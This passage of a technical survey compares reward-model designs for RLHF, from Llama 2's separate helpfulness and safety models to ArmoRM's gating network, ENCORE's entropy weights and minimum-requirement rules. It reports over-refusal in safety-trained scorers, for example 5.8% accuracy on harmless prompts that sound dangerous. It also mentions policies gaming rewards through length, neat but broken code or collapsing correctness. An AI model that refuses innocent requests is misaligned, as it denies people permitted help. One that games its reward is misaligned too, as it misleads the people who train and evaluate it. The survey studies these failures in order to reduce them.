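Some designs fall between a linear head and a full network. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a reward model for research questions, gives each attribute a small transformer (the type of network that language models use) on top of a shared language model. Each head takes the features of the last 50 tokens of the answer as input, not only those of the final token. These heads outperformed heads built from a simpler type of network and used only 300 megabytes of memory. They can extract information that a linear head would miss, but they still depend on the shared features.

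Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) gives each attribute its own adjustments inside the backbone. It freezes a large weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $\Delta W$ as the product of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension is called the rank. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 32, the two thin matrices have about 262,000 weights in total, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. This saves memory but not much compute, because each attribute's corrections change the internal features, so the answer must go through the network once per attribute.

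### Llama 2's two reward models

The best-known example of separate models is *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), for which Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Meta separated them because the two qualities sometimes conflict, which could make it hard for one model to score both well. A joint model would have to learn both which of two answers is better and which prompts seek harmful content.

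Meta separated helpfulness and safety from the beginning. Raters compared pairs of answers under different guidelines for each, and for the safety pairs they also recorded which answers were safe. Only the preferred answer was safe in 18% of the safety pairs, both answers were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. Meta left out any pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

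Each reward model started as a copy of a chat model, with a new head that returned one score. Touvron and colleagues trained both with the Bradley–Terry loss plus a margin, and gave the safety model an extra loss term for telling safe answers from unsafe ones. The extra term raised the share of unsafe answers scoring below 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%, and average accuracy on safety pairs from 63.7% to 64.5%. Separate models make it easy to customise the loss for one attribute, though a developer could also apply a special loss to one head of a shared model.

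The two models' training data overlapped. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, together with equal parts of safety comparisons and open-source data. The safety model was trained on all of Meta's safety comparisons and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, with helpfulness data making up 10% of the mixture. The helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe, because a model that could only detect unsafe answers would have no basis for choosing between them.

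Touvron and colleagues then tested each model on both kinds of comparison. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the rater's preferred answer higher, first for all pairs and then for those where the rater called that answer "significantly better".

| | Helpfulness, all pairs | Helpfulness, clear pairs | Safety, all pairs | Safety, clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 63.2 | 80.7 | 62.8 | 89.9 |
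| Safety model | 56.2 | 64.6 | 64.5 | 94.3 |

Each model was best in its own domain, but the safety model was 7.0 points worse than the helpfulness model on helpfulness, while the helpfulness model was only 1.7 points worse on safety. One likely reason is that the helpfulness model's training data included a substantial share of safety comparisons, so it was already close to being a joint model.

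Touvron and colleagues suggest that the conflict between helpfulness and safety may confuse a reward model during training. Their comparison does not test this directly, because it has no single model trained on all the data from both domains. The two scores can differ sharply. An answer explaining how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, while a refusal to help a user cheat car buyers scored 0.20 and 0.95.

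During reinforcement learning, Meta used only one of the two scores for each answer:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta based the reward on the safety score for prompts it had tagged as ones that might provoke unsafe answers. For all other prompts, it used the helpfulness score unless the safety score fell below 0.15, in which case it used the safety score. It then converted the chosen score from the 0–1 range to an unbounded scale with the logit function, and standardised the results to balance them against the KL penalty.

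On the safety test set, 89% of the answers flagged by the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (its precision), but it caught only 55% of the unsafe answers (its recall), so the tags were essential. The Ponzi answer, for example, would get a reward of 0.21 before rescaling if its prompt were tagged, but 0.98 if it weren't, because its safety score is above the threshold.

A high helpfulness score can't raise the reward of an answer that falls below the threshold. But the rule puts both models' scores on one scale, which can produce odd rankings. On an untagged prompt, a flagged answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a harmless but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets only 0.05.

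### Does mixed training data cause interference?

Some direct evidence comes from *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024), which trained the same 1.8-billion-parameter network on separate and combined datasets. The preference data were over 98% Chinese and covered three kinds of task. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Training data | Role-play | Chitchat | Text creation |
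|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play only | 56.7 | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| Chitchat only | 52.4 | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| Text creation only | 50.8 | 51.0 | 58.1 |
| All three | 52.0 | 51.5 | 54.8 |

Combining the data reduced accuracy by 4.7, 2.8 and 3.3 points, even though the combined model had more training examples. Guessing yields 50%, so the 4.7-point loss on role-play cut the margin above chance from 6.7 points for the specialist to 2.0 for the combined model.

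These are categories of task, though, not attributes. Each pair records one overall preference, so the experiment shows that mixing different kinds of prompts can worsen a small reward model's performance. It does not show that a correctness head would interfere with a verbosity head when both learn from the same answers. All the models also performed close to chance, and a larger network might have had enough capacity for all three tasks.

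Quan's full system does separate attributes. A router sends each prompt to a model for its type of task, and that model has a LoRA expert for each of several capabilities. The role-play model has six experts, including ones for empathy and conversational sense. A small network then combines the experts' internal features into one reward. On role-play, the combined model reached 68% accuracy, compared with 56% for a model trained on overall preferences.

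That 12-point gain has several possible causes. The experts learned from new labels, one set per capability, which Quan obtained from Ernie Bot, a commercial language model. The final network also learned from the 40% of the preference data that the first model had not used. Either could have improved accuracy even if keeping the experts separate did not help. Training took about eight times as long as for a single reward model.

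Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied a conflict closer to the one that worried Meta. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, which has separate subsets for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two families of small language models. For each of these six models, they trained a helpful, a harmless and a mixed reward model, each with three random seeds.

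They used behavioural retention to measure what the mixed models preserved. It takes all the test items that at least one of the two specialists got right and gives the proportion that the mixed model also got right. Average retention was 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks.

Without a baseline, it is hard to tell how severe a loss these figures represent. A model that guessed at random would retain about half of the items on tests with two answers, and a quarter on tests with four. Pooling the specialists also sets a demanding standard, because when only one specialist is right, the mixed model has to match that one.

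In the per-task results that Tanwar and Atanasova report, the mixed models lost much more accuracy on harmlessness than on helpfulness. Averaged over the 17 helpfulness tasks, the helpful models scored 51.3% and the mixed models 50.3%. On the eight harmlessness tasks, the harmless models averaged 70.8% and the mixed models 60.6%. The biggest loss was on Do Not Answer, a set of prompts that call for a refusal, where accuracy fell from 88.7% to 31.2%.

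The harmless models owed part of their advantage to favouring refusals indiscriminately. On a set of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, where the correct choice is to respond, they scored 5.8%, compared with 63.9% for the mixed models and 91.4% for the helpful ones. Mixing the data made the models worse at recognising harmful answers, but it also corrected the extreme bias towards refusals. A harmless model used by itself as a safety scorer would penalise useful answers to innocent questions.

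Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause inside the networks. For each specialist, they identified the 10% of neurons that were most active on its own kind of data. The helpful and harmless sets overlapped by about 50% (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either), compared with 30% for randomly chosen sets with the same distribution across layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one set changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

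They copied activations from each specialist into the mixed model to test whether the shared neurons served both goals or caused a conflict. They scored each task +1 if the two specialists' activations changed the results in the same direction and −1 if they changed them in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for randomly chosen ones, which supports a conflict. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09 respectively, so the evidence is weak.

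The study has two limits that matter for choosing between shared and separate scorers. Its models are small, and conflict over neurons may ease in a larger network. Each mixed model also had only one scalar head, so the experiment does not test multiple heads. In HH-RLHF, labels in the helpful subset can favor an informative answer while those in the harmless subset favor a refusal, and a single head has to fit both with one score. Two heads could score helpfulness and harmlessness separately, although they would still compete for the backbone's features.

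### Comparing three head designs

In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared different head designs on the same data. Their reward model has a 7-billion-parameter backbone and scores answers to questions about images. GPT-4o rated each answer from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. It also chose weights for the two ratings on each question, from full weight on helpfulness for innocuous questions to full weight on harmlessness for clearly dangerous ones. The overall score was the weighted sum of the two ratings.

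The single design has one head that predicts only the overall score. In the sequential design, two heads first learn to predict helpfulness and harmlessness. The developers then freeze those heads and train a small network to turn their two outputs into an overall score. The parallel design learns everything at once, with heads for helpfulness, harmlessness and the overall score on one backbone. Its loss is a weighted combination of the Bradley–Terry loss on the overall score and the squared error on all three scores:

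$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{Bradley–Terry}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{squared error}}$$

The next table gives accuracy on pairs of answers whose labelled scores differed by at least 2 points.

| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | – | – | 79.1 |
| Sequential | 92.6 | 87.9 | 85.5 |
| Parallel | 94.6 | 92.6 | 96.3 |

The parallel design beat the single one by 17.2 points on the overall score, which is good evidence that attribute labels can help a shared network. The size of the gain may be particular to this dataset, however, because the overall label is calculated from the two attribute ratings. Training on those ratings therefore teaches the network to predict the exact inputs to the overall label. Human preferences might not be a simple function of attribute ratings.

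The parallel design also beat the sequential one by much more on the overall score (10.8 points) than on helpfulness (2.0) or harmlessness (4.7), so better attribute scores are probably not the main reason for its overall lead. The correct weights for the two attributes depend on the question. The parallel design's overall head uses the backbone's full feature vector, which contains information about the question, while the sequential design's final network receives only the two attribute scores.

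Wen and colleagues also give a theorem that the parallel design has a lower expected error than the other two. They treat each attribute as an additional source of information about the same network parameters, which reduces the uncertainty of the estimates. Their proof relies on the assumption that the overall score's gradient is positively correlated with each attribute's gradient. Zhang and colleagues, who train scalar and attribute heads together in a similar way, also assume a positive correlation, in their case between the overall preference and the combined attribute scores.

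Gradient correlation can fail when attributes conflict. Suppose the overall score weights helpfulness at 0.7 and harmlessness at 0.3, and the two attributes' gradients have length 1 and a cosine similarity of −0.6, meaning they mostly point in opposite directions. The dot product of the overall gradient and the harmlessness gradient is then $0.7 \times (-0.6) + 0.3 = -0.12$. Because this is negative, the theorem's assumption is false here, and conflicts like this are why a developer would worry about sharing a network.

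Pragma-VL therefore supports joint training over the two alternatives that Wen and colleagues tried. They did not train a separate network for each attribute, so their results do not show whether joint training is better than that.

### Choosing a design

A shared backbone is the sensible default when the same answers have ratings for many attributes and the attributes rarely conflict, as in HelpSteer2. Training and running 5 or 19 separate models would be hard to justify there. Freezing the backbone suits a developer who wants to add and remove attributes with little retraining, or whose datasets differ greatly in size. Training the backbone makes more sense if the frozen features predict an important attribute poorly, which a developer can check by fitting a linear head and measuring its error on held-out ratings.

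A separate model is easier to justify for one or two attributes with special requirements. Safety is often one of these, since it may need adversarial prompts, its own loss and more frequent updates as users find new ways to provoke harmful answers. A developer can retrain a separate safety model without changing the other scores. Separation also keeps damage to one network's features during training from spreading to the other scorers. Their errors are still not fully independent, because models that start from the same pretrained network can share its weaknesses. A specialist should also train on more than its own kind of data, as the harmless models' 5.8% accuracy on innocent prompts shows.

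None of these studies compares a shared network with several heads against separate networks under equal conditions. A fair comparison would start every model from the same base and train it on the same answers and attribute ratings. It would include a scalar model, a frozen backbone with several heads, a trained backbone with several heads, and one full network per attribute. Since separate networks have more parameters in total, it would also need a larger shared model that matched their combined size. The most informative test items would be ones where the attributes conflict, and repeating the experiment at several sizes would show whether interference fades as networks grow.

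## Combining the scores: fixed weights, gating networks and minimum requirements

A multi-attribute reward model can't rank two answers until some rule, called a scalarisation, turns its scores into one number. Two reasonable scalarisations can rank the same two answers in opposite orders, so the choice of scalarisation can matter as much as the accuracy of the scores.

### Fixed weights

The simplest scalarisation is a weighted sum,

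$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the score on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The table applies two sets of weights to the answers about household cleaners. Answer A is detailed but plays down a dangerous combination, and answer B is brief and leads with the warning.

| Helpfulness weight | Correctness weight | Safety weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.22 | 3.02 |
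| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.98 | 3.48 |

If helpfulness keeps twice the weight of correctness, the ranking flips once the weight on safety passes 0.16.

A weighted sum is a compensatory rule, meaning that a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another. The weights determine how much of one attribute is needed to offset the other. With weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, one point of helpfulness offsets six points of safety. An answer that drops four points in safety, from the best score to the worst, loses only 0.4 from its total, and an extra two-thirds of a point of helpfulness makes up the difference.

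Putting a weight of 0.6 on safety for every prompt would fix the ranking of A and B but cause errors on other prompts. Suppose a user asks for help with algebra and both answers are harmless, but the safety head mistakenly scores one of them 0.3 points lower. At a weight of 0.6, that error lowers the answer's total score by 0.18, enough to cancel a 0.9-point lead in correctness at a weight of 0.2. The main argument for letting the weights depend on the prompt is that safety should have a large weight for the question about cleaners and a small one for algebra.

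An attribute's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. Coherence barely varies in HelpSteer2, so even a large weight on it would rarely change a ranking there. Weights tuned on one dataset can therefore work badly on another. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) also object to tuning fixed weights by trying many combinations on the benchmark itself and keeping the best, as some developers do. The benchmark score then partly reflects the search.

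### ArmoRM's gating network

ArmoRM sets its weights with a gating network, a small network that takes the prompt as input and returns one weight for each of the 19 attributes.

1. The backbone processes the prompt and the answer together. The gate takes the feature vector at the last token of the prompt. Because the backbone reads from left to right, this vector contains no information about the answer, and computing it costs nothing extra.
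2. The vector passes through three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, which produce 19 raw numbers.
3. A softmax function turns the raw numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. With only three attributes, for instance, raw numbers of 2.0, 2.0 and 3.1 would become weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.
4. The model multiplies each attribute score by its weight and adds up the results.

To train the gate, Wang and colleagues froze the backbone and the 19 heads and used the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs. They also trained a single multiplier, $\beta$, for the final reward, starting at 100. The attribute ratings run from 0 to 1, so without a multiplier, even a one-point difference between two answers would give the higher-scoring one only a 73% predicted probability of being preferred. With $\beta = 100$, a difference of 0.02 gives 88%.

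The gate has about 6.3 million weights, less than 0.1% as many as the backbone, and Wang and colleagues trained it on one GPU.

For any single prompt, the gate's weights are constants, so the whole calculation collapses into one linear head. If $w_i$ is the weight vector of head $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is the gate's weight for it on prompt $x$, then before any correction for length

$$R = \Big(\sum_i g_i(x)\, w_i\Big)^{\top} h$$

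A scalar reward model projects every answer onto the same direction, whereas ArmoRM uses a different direction for each prompt. Researchers who study the internals of reward models have to account for this difference. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) provides the average of ArmoRM's 19 heads as a rough overall direction, but according to its documentation, treating any single direction as ArmoRM's true one would be misleading.

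Two answers to the same prompt always get the same weights, so ArmoRM is still compensatory, meaning that a high score on one attribute can offset a low score on another. The gate can give safety a large weight, but it can't enforce a minimum safety score.

### Correcting for verbosity

Most of ArmoRM's attribute scores rise with verbosity. Since the gate's weights can't be negative, it has no way to cancel that tendency, and the total would favour long answers too. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust every score before the gate's weights apply:

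$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is chosen so that the adjusted score has zero Spearman correlation with the verbosity score on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. Spearman correlation compares rankings and ignores the sizes of the differences.

If $\lambda$ for helpfulness is 0.5, answer A's helpfulness score falls from 3.5 to $3.5 - 0.5 \times 3.0 = 2.0$, and B's falls from 2.8 to $2.8 - 0.5 \times 1.0 = 2.3$. After the correction, B scores higher than A on helpfulness, as it would for any $\lambda$ above 0.35.

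Zero correlation on UltraFeedback doesn't guarantee zero correlation on other data. With ordinary linear correlation, the $\lambda$ that removes the correlation is the number of points a score rises for each extra point of verbosity. If helpfulness rises by 0.5 points in the reference data, $\lambda$ is 0.5. On prompts where it rises by only 0.2, the corrected score falls by 0.3 for each point of verbosity, so the model penalises length. On prompts where it rises by 0.8, the corrected score still rises by 0.3, so a bias towards long answers remains.

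Even on the reference data, the correction may not remove all dependence on length. A score can have zero overall correlation with verbosity and still rise with length among short answers and fall among long ones. The correction also applies to each attribute separately, but the gate then combines the attributes in proportions that change with the prompt, so the total can become correlated with verbosity again.

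The verbosity score is predicted by a head trained on HelpSteer, where raters judged length relative to the request. If a policy learns to write longer answers that this head doesn't score as verbose, subtracting the score won't penalise the extra length. The subtraction also doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so longer answers lose some reward even when they are better.

### What ArmoRM's benchmark results show

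ArmoRM was the top model on RewardBench when it came out in 2024. The table compares it with the scalar Bradley–Terry model whose backbone it uses.

| RewardBench section | Bradley–Terry model | ArmoRM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 | −2.5 |
| Chat with deceptive wrong answers | 65.1 | 76.8 | +11.7 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 | +4.4 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 | +10.9 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 | −0.6 |
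| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 | +5.4 |

The 5.4-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of either the gate or the 19 heads, because the verbosity correction and the gate's training data may also have helped. The gate was trained on about a million preference pairs, including 80,000 from a dataset of step-by-step mathematics and 50,000 about code, the two subjects that the reasoning section tests. Further training on the same pairs might have improved the scalar model as well.

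Wang and colleagues do not report two comparison models that would have settled much of this. The first would keep ArmoRM's heads and verbosity correction but learn a single fixed set of weights from the same million pairs. The second would be the scalar model with its head retrained on those pairs.

ArmoRM did less well on harder tests of reasoning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well reward models separate correct from incorrect answers written by the same language model. This is the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. ArmoRM reached 0.66 on mathematics and only 0.54 on code. Averaged over answers from four language models, it scored 0.61, matching the scalar Skywork reward model of the same size and just below another scalar model, Athene (0.62).

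Scalar models have since scored higher. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model, at 95.0 on the original RewardBench. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues report 76.5 for INF-ORM. Their highest score is 84.1, for a later Skywork model with only 8 billion parameters. Their table of 21 leading models, in which the lowest score is 72.5, does not include ArmoRM.

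That table includes QRM, a successor to ArmoRM that predicts a distribution of possible scores for each attribute instead of a single number. Its 27-billion-parameter version scored 76.7, while a scalar Skywork model of the same size, also built on Google's Gemma 2, scored 75.8. The much smaller model at the top scored 7.4 points higher than QRM, which suggests that training data and methods have mattered more to benchmark accuracy than the number of outputs.

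### Setting weights from the ratings themselves

A gating network has to be trained on preference data, and its hidden layers make it hard to tell how it produces the attribute weights. ENCORE avoids both problems by calculating one fixed set of weights from the attribute ratings. It is designed for safety reward models, in which each head scores one rule, such as respecting privacy or not encouraging violence.

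Li and colleagues used ten rules and about 70,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from the team behind BeaverTails. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rated every answer on every rule from 0 to 1. The researchers then measured how spread out each rule's ratings were, using entropy:

$$H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z) \log p_k(z)$$

Here $p_k(z)$ is the share of answers that got rating $z$ on rule $k$. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate at picking the answer that people preferred, and the correlation between entropy and accuracy across the ten rules was −0.93.

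ENCORE therefore gives high-entropy rules less weight:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly entropy counts, and Li and colleagues set it to 2. Suppose one rule's ratings are spread evenly over five values (entropy 1.61), while 90% of another rule's ratings are one value and 10% are another (entropy 0.33). The second rule then gets 1.9 times the weight of the first.

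On the safety section of RewardBench, Li and colleagues compared ENCORE against equal weights and against a learned gate like ArmoRM's, using the same kind of multi-head model for each. The table leaves out three of the section's five parts, where all the methods scored between 97% and 100%.

| Weights | Do Not Answer | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous | All safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 79.4 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
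| Learned gate | 77.2 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| ENCORE | 91.9 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

ENCORE ranked about 18 more of the section's 740 pairs correctly than the learned gate did. It gained about 20 pairs on Do Not Answer, where the better answer is a refusal, and lost about three on the harmless prompts. The gate beat equal weights by only about four pairs. Since all ten heads score some aspect of safety, a gate has less to gain from varying the weights by prompt on this test than it would on a mixture of safety, mathematics and code.

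None of these versions matched an existing scalar model. ENCORE's backbone was initialised from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Skywork model of that size scored 92.7 on the same safety section and 96.4 on the harmless prompts, where ENCORE scored 72.4. ENCORE was the best way to weight these heads, but the heads scored refusals too highly.

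Evidence from a second backbone is unclear. In the published table, ENCORE scores 83.1 overall, against 77.7 for equal weights, but its scores on the five parts give an overall score of 87.3. The same five scores appear in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), an extended version of the paper, for a different experiment on the first backbone. One of the two rows is probably a copying error.

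The theory behind ENCORE is weaker than the correlation. Li and colleagues prove that a rule gets almost no weight in Bradley–Terry training if it doesn't rate preferred answers above rejected ones, and they treat this as a property of high entropy. But a high-entropy rule can also be accurate. If a rule gives every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0, its ratings have the maximum entropy for two values, and it is right every time. Entropy measures how spread out the ratings are, which can reflect noise or real differences in quality.

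The strong correlation in their data suggests that high entropy mostly reflected noise for these safety rules. The extended version found similar correlations with a smaller model as the rater (−0.94) and with 20 rules (−0.89), though all the tests used safety data. For an attribute such as correctness, on which answers really vary a lot, penalizing entropy could reduce the weight of the most useful score. Developers should check each attribute's accuracy on preference pairs before using entropy as a substitute for it.

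### Choosing rules for each pair of answers

When a list of rules is long, most of them are irrelevant to any given prompt. Li, Gao and colleagues started with 100 safety rules and selected five for each prompt and pair of answers. They favoured rules on which the two answers' ratings differed most, with a bonus for rules whose text was similar to the prompt. For answers A and B, the ratings differ by 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.2 on correctness and 2.8 on safety, so this method would select safety first.

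Finding the largest differences directly requires ratings on all 100 rules. To avoid this, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the five best rules from the prompt and the two answers. A larger model then rated both answers on those five rules, and the answer with the higher average became the preferred one. The researchers further trained a Skywork reward model on 1,000 pairs labelled this way.

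| How the 1,000 pairs got their labels | RewardBench safety |
|---|---|
| Five selected rules | 95.1 |
| All 100 rules | 93.9 |
| GPT-4's direct choice, without rules | 93.4 |
| Five random rules for each pair | 93.3 |
| The same five random rules for every pair | 92.9 |

Selecting rules gets about nine more of the 740 pairs right than using all 100 rules. As with ENCORE, the gain came mostly from Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 81.6% to 91.2%, and accuracy on harmless prompts fell slightly, from 95.6% to 93.2%. Selection makes the labels more sensitive to an answer's worst violation, which seems to push the reward model towards refusals.

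The selected rules affect only the labels. The final reward model is scalar, so a user can't look up which rules led to an answer's low score.

Choosing rules separately for each pair can also produce contradictory labels. Suppose three answers have ratings of (1, 0.5, 0), (0, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0, 1) on three rules, and each pair is judged only by the rule on which the two answers differ most. Answer 1 then beats answer 2, answer 2 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 1. No scalar reward can reproduce that cycle. Weights that depend only on the prompt can't produce cycles, because each answer gets one total.

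### Minimum requirements

Under a non-compensatory rule, high scores on other attributes cannot make up for a serious failure on one. One such rule uses the lowest attribute score as the reward. Another gives an answer a reward of zero if it fails a minimum requirement and otherwise uses the weighted sum. The table applies both rules to the running example, with the weights that favoured answer A.

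| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 3.22 | 3.02 |
| Lowest of the three scores | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Zero if safety is below 2, otherwise the weighted sum | 0 | 3.02 |

Using the lowest attribute score as the reward ignores the other attributes, so an answer whose weakest attribute is safety gets no credit for becoming more helpful. With a minimum requirement, answers that pass still receive the weighted sum. Llama 2 does something similar by switching to the safety score when that score is below 0.15.

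Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use requirements to train a model that answers questions about images. Each question has its own rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and each criterion is either essential or additional. An answer gets a score from 0 to 1 on each criterion. Its reward is the weighted sum, unless one of these conditions sets it to zero:

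- any essential criterion scores below 0.5
- two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but below 1
- the answer breaks a format rule, for example by repeating itself endlessly or mixing languages

Yu and colleagues adopted this rule because, in a plain weighted sum, good results on additional criteria could offset a failure on an essential one.

Before applying these conditions, they rescale the scores within each group of answers to the same question. Some criteria give nearly every answer a score above 0.9, so without rescaling, an answer with one mistake would get almost the same reward as an answer with ten. The rescaled scores range from 0.5 to 1 if every answer scored above a pass threshold, from 0 to 0.5 if every answer scored at or below it, and from 0 to 1 otherwise.

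Rescaling makes the requirement partly relative to the other answers in the group. Suppose one answer scores 0.95 on two essential criteria and another scores 0.99 on both. After rescaling, the weaker answer has 0.5 on each, which counts as two partial passes, so its reward is zero. In a group where every answer fails one essential criterion to a different degree, the best answer rises to 0.5 and can keep its reward. The policy then has something to learn from even when no answer is good enough. However, the same answer can pass in one group and fail in another, so a developer who needs an absolute safety limit should apply it to the original scores.

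Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three datasets and compared their method with a reward based only on whether the final answer was correct. Average scores on 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. The two methods differed in their criteria, scoring method, rescaling and combination rule, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the zero rule. They also used the same 15 benchmarks to pick the best saved version of the model for each method, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

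Scoring errors do more harm under strict requirements than in a weighted sum, where one wrong criterion shifts the reward slightly. An error on an essential criterion can wipe out the reward of a good answer or let a bad one through. Yu and colleagues' scorer was right on 95.0% of individual criteria, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers. Requirements therefore work best for attributes that a program can check or that the scorer judges very reliably.

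*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026; a different team from ENCORE's) proposes giving a bonus only when an answer meets a requirement. Suppose an answer gets 1 point for being correct and 1 for being short. Under a plain sum, a short wrong answer gets the same reward as a long correct one. The proposed rule gives the point for brevity only if the answer is correct, so a short wrong answer gets 0, a long correct one gets 1 and a short correct one gets 2. Giving brevity a smaller weight was less effective. In the paper's training runs, it delayed the collapse in correctness but did not prevent it.

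### How gates fail

A gate is trained to predict which answer people chose, but the data doesn't record why they chose it. Each training step shifts weight towards attributes that favour the chosen answer by more than the current weighted average does. Suppose raters of programming answers usually choose correct code, which is usually also well formatted. The gate can fit their choices by putting weight on code style. The reward model will then rank neat but broken code too highly once a policy starts to produce it.

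The data may not determine the weights, even when the preferences contain no misleading pattern. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so moving weight from one to the other changes few rankings. Two gates trained from different random starting points could predict preferences equally well but weight the attributes differently. ArmoRM has two helpfulness heads and separate heads for correctness and truthfulness, so the weight on any one of them is a poor measure of that quality's importance.

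A gate can also set the wrong weights for a prompt. The question "My drain cleaner didn't work, what can I pour in next?" has no obviously dangerous words, but a careless answer could lead the user to mix chemicals that give off toxic gas. If the gate treats it as an ordinary household question and gives safety a weight of 0.1, answer A wins, even though the safety head correctly scored it 1.0. The gate can't adjust the weights based on the answer, because its only input is the prompt.

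As a safeguard, the developer can reserve part of the total weight for safety and let the gate distribute the rest. If the developer reserves 20%, the gate's weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.48, 0.24 and 0.28. Answer A then scores 2.78 and B scores 3.18. However, errors in the safety score also have more influence on harmless prompts. A minimum requirement on the safety score would also rule out answer A, and it would affect only answers that fall below the limit.

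Weights alone don't explain why one answer ranks above another. Each attribute contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the two answers' scores, so safety doesn't affect the ranking if both answers are equally safe, even with a weight of 0.6. With weights of 0.2 on helpfulness, 0.2 on correctness and 0.6 on safety, helpfulness contributes −0.14 to B's lead over A, correctness −0.04 and safety +1.68, for a total of 1.50. A developer who wants to explain a decision should report these contributions.

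In ArmoRM, the gate's weights alone also don't show the length penalty. Every adjusted score already has some verbosity subtracted from it, so the total includes a verbosity term with coefficient $-\sum_i g_i(x)\lambda_i$. If every $\lambda_i$ were 0.5, each extra point of verbosity would lower the reward by half a point, whatever weights the gate chose.

To test whether a gating network is worth keeping, a developer can replace its weights with their average over many prompts and count how many rankings change on held-out preference pairs, including pairs where the attributes conflict. If few rankings change, or the gating network's rankings are no more accurate, fixed weights work as well and are easier to inspect.

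## Finding attributes in preference data that has no attribute labels

Attribute ratings are expensive, and raters can only score the attributes they are given. Preference pairs are far more plentiful, and the people who chose between the answers presumably had reasons. Several research groups have therefore tried to use the pairs alone to recover latent attributes, meaning dimensions of preference that nobody labelled. Some use linear algebra to split up the differences between answers. Others treat the data as a mixture of choices by people with different tastes, or look for features that a language model can describe in words.

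### Splitting answer differences into components

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Decomposed Reward Models, which turn one set of preference pairs into many linear heads. The method uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions along which data vary most.

1. A frozen backbone computes a feature vector for every answer. Subtracting the rejected answer's vector from the chosen one's gives a difference vector for each pair, $z = h_c - h_r$.
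2. PCA finds the direction along which the difference vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on.
3. Each direction $w_i$ becomes the weight vector of a linear head.
4. A few choices by a new user determine how much weight each head gets for that user.

The sign of each direction is arbitrary, because if $w$ is a solution then so is $-w$. A head that measures humour may therefore give its highest score to the funniest answer or to the least funny one. Luo and colleagues keep both $w$ and $-w$, so 50 directions give 100 heads.

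The weight of head $i$ for a new user is

$$k_i = \frac{e^{-L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

where $L_i$ is the head's average Bradley–Terry loss on that user's choices. This formula also settles the sign. Suppose the user has made one choice, and some head scores the chosen answer 0.8 higher. The loss is 0.37 for that head and 1.17 for its opposite, so their weights are in the proportion 0.69 to 0.31. The opposite head cancels part of the first, which leaves a net 0.38 in the direction of the user's choice. If the score differences average zero over the user's choices, the two heads cancel completely.

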